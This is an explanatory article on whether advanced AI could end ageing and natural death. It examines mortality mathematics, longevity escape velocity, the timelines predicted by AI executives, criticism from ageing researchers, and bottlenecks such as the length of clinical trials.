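# Claims that advanced AI could end ageing and natural death, and their role in the race to build it

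## What it would mean to end ageing and natural death

Some AI developers, philosophers and futurists hold that advanced artificial intelligence could cure most diseases, stop or reverse ageing, and so remove the natural causes of death within the lifetime of people now alive. Natural death means death from disease or ageing, as opposed to accident, violence or suicide. The hope of defeating it is far older than computers, but it has become a matter of AI policy because it bears on whether to delay building advanced AI. Some 60 million people die each year, and if AI could save most of them, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

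Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do about everything a human mind can. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Neither term has a precise boundary, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) deliberately doesn't define either precisely because his argument doesn't depend on where the line between them falls. Extinction risk is the probability that building superintelligence kills everyone, which people in the field often write as P(doom).

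### Ageing as a rising death rate

Biologists have no agreed definition of biological ageing, as *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* acknowledges at the outset. Demographers define it statistically, as the bodily decline that makes the yearly chance of dying rise with age. An animal whose chance of dying was the same at ninety as at ten might collect scars, but it would not be ageing in this sense. A few species, such as the freshwater polyp *Hydra*, seem to have a risk of death that stays constant with age.

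In humans the rise has a regular shape. Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary who wanted better prices for annuities, showed in 1825 that over much of adult life the death rate grows exponentially. In the modern notation that Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, uses:

μ(x) = α · e^(βx)

Here μ(x) is the death rate at age x, α sets the general level, and β sets how fast the rate climbs. The rate doubles every ln 2 / β years. For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives β as about 0.085, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.085, or a little over eight years.

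A life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age, shows how steeply the risk rises. In Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), *United States Life Tables, 2024*, an American of 20 has a 0.071% chance of dying within the year. At 80 the chance is 4.6%, about 65 times higher. Doubling every eight years would have made it about 180 times higher, but the risk at 20 is greater than that pattern predicts. The death rate has a hump between roughly 10 and 35, which *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics* attributes to accidents and other external causes. Extended back to age 20, the exponential curve for American men predicts a yearly risk of about 0.03%. The actual figure in 2024 was 0.10%, which suggests that most deaths among men of that age have little to do with ageing.

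Gompertz saw this too. He suggested that death has two causes working side by side, one of them plain chance and the other "a deterioration, or an increased inability to withstand destruction". Later actuaries wrote the chance part into the equation as a constant:

μ(x) = α · e^(βx) + γ

To end ageing, in these terms, is to stop the exponential term from growing. The γ stays where it was. (Whether the curve bends at extreme ages is a long-running quarrel. Gompertz noticed that yearly mortality seemed to settle near 25% after 92, while the argument of *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* is the one in its title.)

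β has varied little between populations and over time. Kirkwood describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates, which had very different levels of early death. In all of them, the death rate doubled every eight years or so after about age 40. Australian prisoners in Japanese camps in 1945 died at far higher rates than Australian civilians, but their risk of death rose with age at the same pace. Worse living conditions raise α. Some newer evidence suggests that conditions in early life also affect β, so it isn't perfectly constant, but it is close. Global life expectancy at birth (the average number of years a newborn would live at current death rates) rose from 58 in 1973 to over 73 in 2023 (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*).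 Because β changes so little, very little of that gain need have come from people ageing more slowly.

### Four goals under one name

"Curing ageing" can mean several things, and an argument that establishes one of them can easily be mistaken for proof of another. *All's Well That Ages Well* (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021), by two economists and a biologist, uses fictional characters to distinguish these meanings.

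The most modest goal is to cure particular diseases, but curing even a large group of them would not end natural death. Ashwin and colleagues sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most harm, and identified a group whose burden keeps rising with age, including heart disease, type 2 diabetes, chronic lung and kidney disease, Parkinson's, dementia and some cancers. They calculated that eliminating every disease in this group would raise global life expectancy by 17.4 years, to a little over 90, compared with a gain of 3.3 years from eliminating all the diseases of infancy. Old people would still die of things outside the group, such as gut and respiratory infections. Medicine could cure those too, and in principle curing everything that kills old people would end natural death without stopping ageing. But it would have to cure one disease after another in bodies that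 were less and less able to survive the next.

Lengthening healthy life is a different aim, and it need not lengthen life itself. In what Ellison and colleagues call the Dorian Gray case, health holds up until shortly before death, which comes at the usual time. The opposite is the Struldbrugg case, named after the people in *Gulliver's Travels* who cannot die but still decay. Ellison and colleagues estimate that a 40-year-old American would pay up to about $470,000 for one more year of healthy life expectancy, but only about $230,000 for one more year of life expectancy with health declining on its present schedule. The exact amounts depend heavily on the model. The higher value of healthy life expectancy is unsurprising, and it explains why many researchers on ageing prefer to talk about health rather than length of life.

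Stopping ageing would stop the risk of death from rising with age. Ellison and colleagues model changes in the rate of ageing by multiplying a person's age by a number δ. At δ = 1, people age as they do now. At δ = 0.5, damage builds up half as fast, so the death rate would take about sixteen years to double instead of eight. At δ = 0, health and the risk of death no longer depend on age, and people who get the treatment stay as they are.

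Reversing ageing means repairing damage already present. It is the goal of rejuvenation therapies and of much regenerative medicine, which tries to regrow or replace worn tissue. In the model, this is a reset at 65 that returns a person's health and death rate to what they were at an earlier age. At 2024 American death rates, a 65-year-old has an average of 19.7 years left and a 45-year-old has 36.5, so a single reset from 65 to 45 would add nearly 17 years of life on average. Ageing would then continue as before unless the treatment were repeated.

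### Why the end of ageing would not be immortality

If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person aged 20 to 25, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Bostrom puts that rate at 0.05% to 0.08% a year in developed countries. When the yearly risk of death m is constant, the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and the average remaining life is 1/m. The 1,400-year figure comes from setting m at 0.07%, which gives 1 / 0.0007.

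Lifespans would vary widely around this average. About 7% of people would die within the first century, half would be dead after 990 years, and about 3% would still be alive after 5,000. Accidents and violence would cause most deaths, since external causes already do at ages 20 to 25. *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) reports that even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who expects AI to make death from ageing avoidable around 2032, accepts that people would still die of accidents, violence and infections.

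The figure of 1,400 years is also sensitive to the risk of death used, because dividing by a very small number magnifies small differences. The 2024 risk for an American woman of 20 would give about 2,600 years, and the risk for a man of the same age about 970. Bostrom regards his number as conservative because superintelligence could also make accidents, infections and suicide rarer. That may be right, but the figure also depends on the next thousand years being as peaceful as a rich country is today, which no life table can establish.

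A less noticed assumption is that everyone first becomes young again. The table below shows how long people would live on average if ageing merely stopped at their current age, calculated by the same division from the 2024 risks reported by Arias and colleagues.

| Age | Chance of dying within the year | Average years left at 2024 death rates | Average years left if the risk stopped rising |
|---|---|---|---|
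| 20 | 0.071% | 59.7 | about 1,400 |
| 40 | 0.22% | 41.0 | about 460 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 23.6 | about 110 |
| 80 | 4.6% | 9.4 | about 22 |
| 90 | 13.8% | 4.6 | about 7 |

Completely halting ageing in an 80-year-old would add about twelve years of life. Only reversing ageing would let that person live for anything close to a thousand years. Many people now alive are well past 25, so the promise of enormously long lives for them depends on rejuvenation, which is medically harder than halting ageing.

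### How many deaths are due to ageing

*Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (2025), a paper from the Global Burden of Disease study, puts deaths worldwide in 2023 at 60.1 million, or about 165,000 a day. Other writers' figures range from 150,000 a day, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu used in a talk at the World Economic Forum in 2009, to Bostrom's 170,000. These totals include every cause of death, including car crashes and malaria in small children.

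The share of deaths due to ageing depends on what counts as a death from ageing. The most widely quoted answer is two-thirds, or 100,000 a day, though two-thirds of the 2023 total would be about 110,000. That answer owes much to Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who has campaigned for decades for research into rejuvenation. In *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine*, he argues that Alzheimer's is a disease of old age only because it is a late stage of something that goes on throughout life. He says the same of the other diseases of old age, and concludes that all of them are parts of ageing and that whatever kills older people is death from ageing. In an interview for Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, he gave a more usable test, counting deaths from causes that rarely kill young adults.

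This rule is broad enough to count a heavy smoker's heart attack at 58 as a death from ageing, even though smoking contributed a lot to it. That is defensible here because the aim is to estimate how many deaths would not have happened in younger bodies, and even heavy smokers rarely have heart attacks at 25. The rule is still a convention, and other researchers decide disease by disease. *Measuring population ageing*, for example, classes 92 of 293 causes of ill health as age-related.

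As a rough check, if each of the world's roughly 8 billion people had a 0.07% risk of dying each year, about 5.6 million would die annually, or 15,000 a day. The drop from 165,000 a day is bigger than de Grey's 100,000 or 110,000, partly because it would also include preventing the deaths of 4.67 million children under five each year. Those children do not die of ageing, and most could be saved without superintelligence. Estimates that multiply days of delay by 170,000 deaths include them too.

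### Longevity escape velocity

This would not have to happen all at once. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, pointed out that people could stay ahead of ageing before anyone had abolished it, if medicine improved fast enough. He called the threshold "actuarial escape velocity". It is now usually called longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes.

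His original statement is about death rates. Each birthday moves a person to an age with a higher risk of death, while progress may be lowering the risk at every age. At the ages when most people die, one extra year of age raises the death rate by about 10%, so the two effects cancel if death rates at each age fall by about 10% a year. If they fall faster, remaining life expectancy grows as a person gets older.

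A 70-year-old American has a 1.8% chance of dying this year. At 2024 rates, her chance will be 4.6% when she is 80. If death rates at all ages fell by 9% a year, after ten years they would be at 0.91^10, or 39%, of their old level. Her risk at 80 would then be 39% of 4.6%, or 1.8%, the same as it was at 70. If death rates fell by only 2% a year, her risk would still more than double over the decade, to 3.8%.

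Ageing still exists in this example. Someone who is 70 in the year she turns 80 has a risk of just 0.7%, so being ten years older multiplies the risk by about two and a half, just as it did before. But medicine now improves as fast as her body declines.

De Grey thought the threshold was closer than it sounds because early treatments would not need to be very good. A therapy that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give its first users about twenty more years, during which researchers could develop the next one. He reckoned that if the 10% decline began and never stopped, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Being slightly too old for the first treatments could therefore mean gaining a few more frail years instead of centuries.

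Escape velocity is a rate of progress, and it works only if the risk of death keeps falling. A person who depends on it does not stay young if progress stops. If research stalled in the year our 80-year-old's risk reached 1.8%, that risk would immediately start rising again, doubling every eight years or so.

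## Who predicts that AI will end ageing, and by when

The best-known predictions come from people who run AI companies and from a few futurists who were forecasting the end of ageing long before those companies existed. Their predictions differ, and some of these people promise more when speaking than in print.

### The claims, from weakest to strongest

The mildest version is that AI will soon cure most diseases. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, made a similar claim on American television in 2025. He believes the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Designing one drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and he thought AI could cut the time to months or even weeks. In *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind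 CEO Interview)* (2026), he said that a drug found by AI would still need laboratory tests and clinical trials. His interviewer inferred that if the search takes weeks and the trials take ten years, the cure is still ten years away.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has made the same sort of claim several times. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that mostly argues for slowing AI down, wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He went further in two videos that circulated in November, both transcribed by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*. In one, Amodei predicts that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In the other, he extends the prediction to "every disease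 you can think of" but is much vaguer about the date, saying "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly". He is probably being more candid there than in the other two predictions. The difference between ten and fifteen years also matters a good deal to anyone who counts the lives lost in each year of delay.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that doubling the human lifespan in five to ten years "is not at all crazy" if "we really get this AI stuff right", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He reasoned that AI might fit a century of biology into those years, and that a century of biology would have doubled lifespans anyway. His argument depends heavily on that assumption about what biology would have achieved in a century, which has little to do with AI.

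The doubling he was asking for would raise world life expectancy from 73 to 146. Because the death rate doubles about every eight years of age, halving it at every age adds about eight years of life. By that rough calculation, doubling life expectancy this way would take nine halvings, leaving death rates at every age at about one five-hundredth of today's. Medicine is very unlikely to manage that one disease at a time, so in practice doubling lifespan means slowing or reversing ageing.

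Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who joined Google in 2012, predicts longevity escape velocity by 2032. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) reports his reasoning that by then researchers will be able to check every possible treatment, and life expectancy will rise by a year per year, then faster. His date depends on computers generating and testing millions of possible treatments for each problem, and on human trials using "simulated humans" by 2030. That would leave two years between the first such trials and treatments that raise real people's life expectancy faster than they age. The interview made headlines in June 2026, but Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* notes that the claim was not new and that an existing clip had spread worldwide.

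Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, has used the strongest wording. At a *Wall Street Journal* technology event in November 2026, he predicted "real significant strides" on health and curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). He then spoke of "even just thinking about death becoming a choice" and said that all of this was possible. He gave a timeframe for the strides but not for death becoming a choice, and "strides" is so vague that it is hard to imagine a result in 2028 that would prove him wrong. Making death literally optional would also require more than ending ageing, because medicine would have to prevent deaths from accidents and violence.

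Elon Musk's claim has no date either. *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an interview in which Musk said the problem was not particularly hard. He argued that people are "pre-programmed to die", so changing the program would lengthen their lives. Nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, so he inferred that some clock keeps the body's parts ageing together, and that it "must be incredibly obvious". This argument is weak because parts can age together without a clock, as two tyres on the same axle do. The body is also less synchronised than he suggests, since the ovaries stop working around the age of 50, decades before most hearts do.

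Turned into calendar years, the predictions look like this:

| Speaker and date | What AI would achieve | By when | Stated condition or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2025 | End of disease "within reach" | about 2035 | Drugs must still pass trials |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Most major diseases cured | 2031–2036 | "Could", if people wield AI carefully |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Major diseases become "relics of the past" | before the end of 2036, or as late as 2041 | "If we do this right" |
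| Amodei, January 2025 | Lifespan doubled | 2030–2035 | AI compresses a century of biology |
| Kurzweil, 2026 | Escape velocity | 2032 | Trials on simulated humans by 2030 |
| Brockman, November 2026 | Death "a choice" | no date | "Possible" |
| Musk, January 2026 | Longer life by changing the "program" | no date | None |

### How earlier dates have held up

Kurzweil's predicted date has moved little, while most forecasts of this kind are pushed back about as fast as time passes. Scientific American reported that when he and the physician Terry Grossman were promoting a regime of 250 supplements a day and weekly intravenous "nutritionals", the goal was to survive until 2030. He later told several outlets that longevity escape velocity could come as early as 2029, according to Popular Mechanics' *Longevity Escape Velocity*. In his 2024 book he wrote "by around 2030", and in interviews in 2026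 he gave the date as 2032.

Kurzweil now expects less to happen by 2030 than he once did. In the supplement days, he predicted that by then biotechnology would halt ageing and tiny robots would reverse it, allowing people to live forever. In the 2024 book, as Switzer quotes it, he expects "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity by 2030, and ageing to be largely overcome by the end of the 2030s. Switzer also observes that Kurzweil has been right mostly about computers, and that he has usually expected advances in biology and medicine too soon. In 2009, a paper in *The Lancet* forecast that more than half of babies then being born would reach 100. Kurzweil called the estimate of 100 "absurd" because he expected much longer lives, The Washington Times (2009) reported.

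In 2005, The Atlantic's *The Coming Death Shortage* quoted the MIT biologist Leonard Guarente as saying, "In ten years we'll have a pill that will give you twenty years." More than twenty years later, no such pill exists. De Grey now gives odds instead of a deadline. The encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity* quotes him as putting the chance of reaching it by 2036 at 50%. This is a more honest way to forecast, but a miss in 2036 would not show he was wrong. The geneticist George Church, another optimist, has suggested 2050.

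Until the mid-2010s, most of this discussion took place among futurists and longevity enthusiasts. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban brought the idea to a wide readership with *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay on the site *Wait But Why*. Urban drew on Kurzweil and Bostrom, and subtitled the second part "Our Immortality or Our Extinction". He presented the end of ageing and human extinction as the two possible outcomes of a gamble on superintelligence, a framing that recurs in much of the later argument.

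### How researchers on ageing replied

S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, has disputed predictions like these for over twenty years. In November 2026 he dismissed escape velocity as voodoo demography, according to 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the dispute. He was responding to Kurzweil's 2029 date, which still circulates, but his objection would hardly change if the date were three years later.

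A 2024 study in *Nature Aging* examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with some of the longest-lived populations. The rise in life expectancy slowed in most of these places. Across the eight countries and Hong Kong, life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years, and each further year required a larger fall in death rates than the one before. Kurzweil says that research already gives back about four months of life for every year lived. A rise of 6.5 years over 29 years is a little under three months per year, compared with the twelve needed for escape velocity.

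Kurzweil argues that AI will break the trend of slow progress, so the trend alone doesn't show that he is wrong. Olshansky's team judged radical life extension implausible this century unless scientists can slow biological ageing substantially, and Kurzweil would agree that it depends on this. The gerontologists whom Ynetnews cites add that vaccines, antibiotics and sanitation extended life expectancy by decades in the twentieth century largely by saving people who would have died young, a gain that medicine can't repeat.

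Olshansky also objects that life extension is slow to prove. To show that a treatment adds twenty years of life, researchers would have to follow people for those twenty years and count deaths from every cause, because a person saved from one disease may soon die of another. So even a drug that worked in 2029 might not be proven for decades. This is true of a single treatment, but escape velocity across a whole country would be easier to detect. If death rates in old age fell by 10% a year, de Grey's threshold, they would be down by about 40% after five years, which would be clear in national statistics. Kurzweil's "most diligent and informed people", however, might be too few to show up in those figures.

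Some researchers worry more about the damage that such promises do to their field. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes a 2025 meeting about a prize of up to $81 million for a treatment that would make people's muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger by 2030. Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute, a centre for research on ageing in California, warned against overpromising. "I do worry for the credibility of our field!" he said. Some people who write about the science are also optimists. Andrew Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, asks whether people now in middle age could narrowly miss treatments that save their children, though he calls literal immortality "very, very hard".

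### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of the people making these predictions would profit if the public believed them. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in an offering of about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the largest on record in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Amodei's videos about diseases becoming relics were circulating in the days before the offering. In late 2025, OpenAI was reportedly preparing its own share offering at a value of up to $1 trillion, and Fortune (2025) described Brockman as the man in charge of its enormous data-centre programme. Hassabis has also run Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Musk's company Tesla makes a humanoid robot that he says could outperform human surgeons. Kurzweil's interest is more personal, since he is 78 and says he intends to live long enough to benefit.

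A financial interest in the predictions doesn't make them false, since whether a drug can slow ageing depends on what happens in cells. The belief may also come first, because someone convinced that AI will cure cancer has a good reason to start an AI company. Amodei was talking about doubled lifespans almost two years before the share sale. He also gives personal reasons for his urgency: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Some people in the industry may believe the promise enough to risk their health. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, claims that AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are so sure of a cure for cancer. Sankar called this a delusion, and the story is hearsay, but if true it would be stronger evidence of sincerity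 than public statements are.

A speaker's stake in a prediction makes it less credible when the speaker gives no argument for it. Hassabis's account of drug design and Kurzweil's plan for simulated trials are arguments that anyone with the right knowledge can check. "Less than a decade" is a judgement without an argument, and the head of a company about to sell shares would have had reason to say it whether or not the evidence was good. Sceptics have interests too, since a research institute that depends on grants and public trust has reason to distance itself from talk of immortality whether or not the biology supports it.

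### Is curing disease the real aim?

Torres argues that Amodei's ultimate goal is a superintelligence that invents radical enhancements and eventually replaces the human condition with a "posthuman" one. In Torres's view, Amodei's talk of curing diseases is "part of a marketing strategy to trick people" into thinking he is on humanity's side. Torres regards Amodei as a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology.

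The main evidence is a passage from *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay on what AI could do for the world. In it, he expects weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes to "be fully under people's control". He calls this "biological freedom", the idea that everyone should be able to choose what they want to become. Torres thinks this is a less strange-sounding name for "morphological freedom", an older transhumanist term for a right to transform one's own body.

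Torres is right that this goes well beyond medicine, since recovering from a disease such as Alzheimer's doesn't require control over one's appearance. The charge of trickery is harder to sustain. Amodei published the passage under his own name and links to the essay in the opening paragraph of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so it is unlikely that he meant to hide it. The passage is also about individual choice. Such choices might together produce a world with no room for unmodified people, but Torres presents that possible consequence as Amodei's purpose. Even if Amodei did have a hidden purpose, that would not show whether the cures will arrive.

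Torres's claim about what the public is hearing is better supported. In the September sentence and both November videos, Amodei talks about diseases and does not mention longer lifespans. Yet at Davos he had called a doubled lifespan the "grand vision". No one has ever lived to 150, so living that long would not restore anything that disease had taken away. People who want cancer eradicated may well want to live to 150 too, but that is a separate question, which talk of cures does not raise.

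## The argument that AI could do a century of medical research in a decade

Most people who predict that AI will end disease or ageing give little argument for it, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) argues at length that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for weeks, direct laboratory equipment, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. On an aggressive timetable, he put the results 7 to 12 years away, between 2031 and 2036. The "next 5–10 years" in his September 2026 essay covers the same period, so his estimate is no later than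 it was in 2024.

### How the argument runs

Many biologists have doubted that AI can help them much, because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei answers that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" doing the whole job. It would choose questions, invent methods and run experiments, either through robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. The rest of the argument depends on this premise, because an AI that only analysed data would stop being useful wherever the data ran out.

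He then claims that most progress in biology comes from a very small number of discoveries, by which he means tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that there is about one such discovery a year and that they arguably drive more than half of all progress. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, they would come at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many began as poorly funded side projects, and most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Some could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

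The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but nobody showed that they defend bacteria against viruses until 2007, and the proposal to edit genes with them came in 2012. For most of that delay, nobody knew what the sequences did, and finding out took experiments as well as insight. The point about repeat discoverers is also weaker than it looks, because a big discovery brings a scientist more money, a better laboratory and first pick of the students.

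Even if the tenfold figure is right, it applies only to these key discoveries. If they supply half of all progress and the other half doesn't speed up, total progress would run at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times its present rate. That would still give 55 years of progress in ten, just inside Amodei's range, so this part of the argument leaves some room for error. The next part leaves less, because a discovery doesn't help patients until somebody has turned it into a treatment and tested it.

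Amodei acknowledges that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He borrows from economics the idea that an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Extra intelligence likewise adds little when something else is scarce. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing or too noisy to use. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them well. Laws, institutions and habits also limit what people can do, as does physics. He expects AI to find ways around most of these obstacles eventually, but not around the limits set by physics.

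Because of these limits, he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, although both would be a hundredfold speed-up. This is because some experiments have to follow others, each takes a certain time, and working on many things at once doesn't shorten the sequence. He also expects AI to go on improving well past the level of a Nobel prizewinner, but thinks that beyond some point extra intelligence will matter less than these delays, so the speed-up depends heavily on how long the sequence takes.

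### Fast thinking and slow testing

A drug might take three years to design and seven to test (round figures, since real trials vary a good deal). If AI makes design 100 times faster, the three years become eleven days, but the drug still takes a little over seven years to arrive. The whole process is about 1.4 times faster (10 / 7.03), and even instant design would barely improve on that.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work that people do with AI:

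S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that speeds up, N is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. However large N gets, S can't exceed 1 / (1 − p). In the example p is 0.3, so the ceiling is 1.43. The table shows what happens when testing speeds up too.

| Design | Testing | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
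| 100 times faster | unchanged | 7.0 years | 1.4 |
| 100 times faster | twice as fast | 3.5 years | 2.8 |
| 100 times faster | 5 times faster | 1.4 years | 7 |
| 100 times faster | 7.2 times faster | 1.0 year | 10 |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires testing to shrink from seven years to just under one. Amodei's essay assumes a drug will take about a year from start to finish, and in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Others think AI is speeding up the wrong part. Santoro (2026) argues that the search for molecules, which AI has transformed, was never the expensive or failure-prone part of making a medicine. Ben Liu, who runs Formation Bio, also thinks discovery is no longer the bottleneck, according to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, though his company is betting that trials can be made faster.

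The most detailed model of the problem comes from a team in Vienna. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. From the upper end of that range, they assumed that future AI could do the thinking in research 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster. They then added a third kind of time, which nobody can compress because cells and animals need it to grow:

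total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of waiting for biological processes. Making the thinking 100 times faster cuts the project to about 12 months, a threefold gain. Making the laboratory work 25 times faster as well cuts it to 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. The waiting still takes 3 months, so its share of the project rises from 8% to 83%.

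This matches Amodei's tenfold estimate, but the project is the size of a PhD and includes no clinical trial. The result also depends heavily on biology taking only three of the 36 months. If it took nine, with three left for laboratory work, the same AI would need 9.4 months, a speed-up of less than fourfold.

Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about the assumed speed-ups. Seven thought the figures were too high for running experiments, and seven thought they were too high for generating hypotheses. The researchers' own projects had taken six years on average, and one said that drawing blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately. The sample is small, and the doubts about generating hypotheses, which date from 2025, probably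 hold up less well now than the point about drawing blood.

AI's successes in mathematics don't show that it could speed up medical research as much. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that mathematicians can keep the whole cycle of searching, working and checking inside a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove the bottleneck of checking results. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes, while an animal experiment can take months.

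### Whether better drugs would need shorter trials

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of survival, and only a huge study can distinguish such a small benefit from chance. A very effective drug would take less time to test. His example is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, arguably should have approved in about two. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked regulators to prepare for many treatments that "work really well out of the blue".

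Statistics supports him up to a point. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of people a trial needs in each of its two groups is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average share of people who suffer the bad outcome and d is the difference between the treated and untreated groups. (With that many people, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.) Because d is squared, doubling the difference cuts the size of the trial to about a quarter.

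Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training who writes about drug development, thinks Amodei conflates a drug's chance of passing its trials with the time the trials take. Her example in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) is osteoporosis, the disease that makes bones brittle. Experiments on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% of the final, large trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. They cost $500 million or more, and only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage trials.

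Both of them can be right, because a drug that is likely to work may still have only a small effect. Suppose that 2% of patients break a bone each year. By the rule above, a three-year trial of a drug that prevented a fifth of fractures would need about 12,000 people. If the drug prevented every fracture, a one-year trial with 2,000 people would be plenty, since 20 fractures in one group and none in the other could hardly be chance. So Teslo is right that a high success rate doesn't shorten trials, but a very large benefit does. The COVID-19 vaccine trials were also helped by how fast the disease was spreading, which let them collect enough cases within months.

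A treatment that completely stopped ageing in people of 70 would make no visible difference to deaths in the first year, because treated and untreated people would both have the 1.8% risk of death that 70-year-old Americans had in 2024. The difference would appear only as the untreated group's risk rose by about 10% a year. A trial that counted deaths would need about 370,000 people to detect the effect in two years, or about 8,500 in five. A treatment that made 70-year-olds as robust as 40-year-olds would be far easier to test, because their yearly risk of death would immediately fall to 0.22%. A one-year trial with about 1,300 people would detect that.

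Amodei's reply therefore works well for rejuvenation, if anyone achieves it, but badly for treatments that only halt ageing. It also doesn't address side effects that take years to appear, which are a bigger worry with a treatment that healthy people might take for decades.

### Testing many drugs at once

Amodei also replies that AI could run a great many projects in parallel. This is a good answer to the drug calculation as it stands, because the calculation gives the time one drug takes, while a century of progress depends on how many useful treatments arrive.

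Suppose AI designs ten times as many drugs each year as people do now, all just as good, and researchers test them all at the same time. If testing takes seven years, the first of these drugs reach patients after seven years. After ten years, patients would have about 37 years' worth of new drugs at today's rate, with 7 from drugs that were already in trials and 30 from AI-designed drugs that arrived in the last three years. If testing takes one year, the ten-year total would be about 91. After five years, the totals would be 5 with seven-year testing and 41 with one-year testing.

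Parallel work can thus produce decades of progress even with slow trials, but most of that progress comes late. Parallel work would also require roughly ten times as many trial patients, doctors and clinics. AI could make recruitment easier by searching health records for suitable patients, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes, but it can't increase the number of people with a rare disease.

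A harder problem is that researchers learn little while they wait for a trial to finish. With seven-year trials, a decade has room for one full round of testing and the start of another. Amodei himself expects drug development to need "a few tries". One round might be enough for a disease that doctors already partly understand, but ageing would surely need several, and each could start only after researchers had learned something from the previous one.

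### Which bottlenecks could go

The most promising reply is that AI could change the experiments themselves. Amodei hopes for cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict much better what will happen in people. He thinks this is particularly important for ageing, which "plays out over decades".

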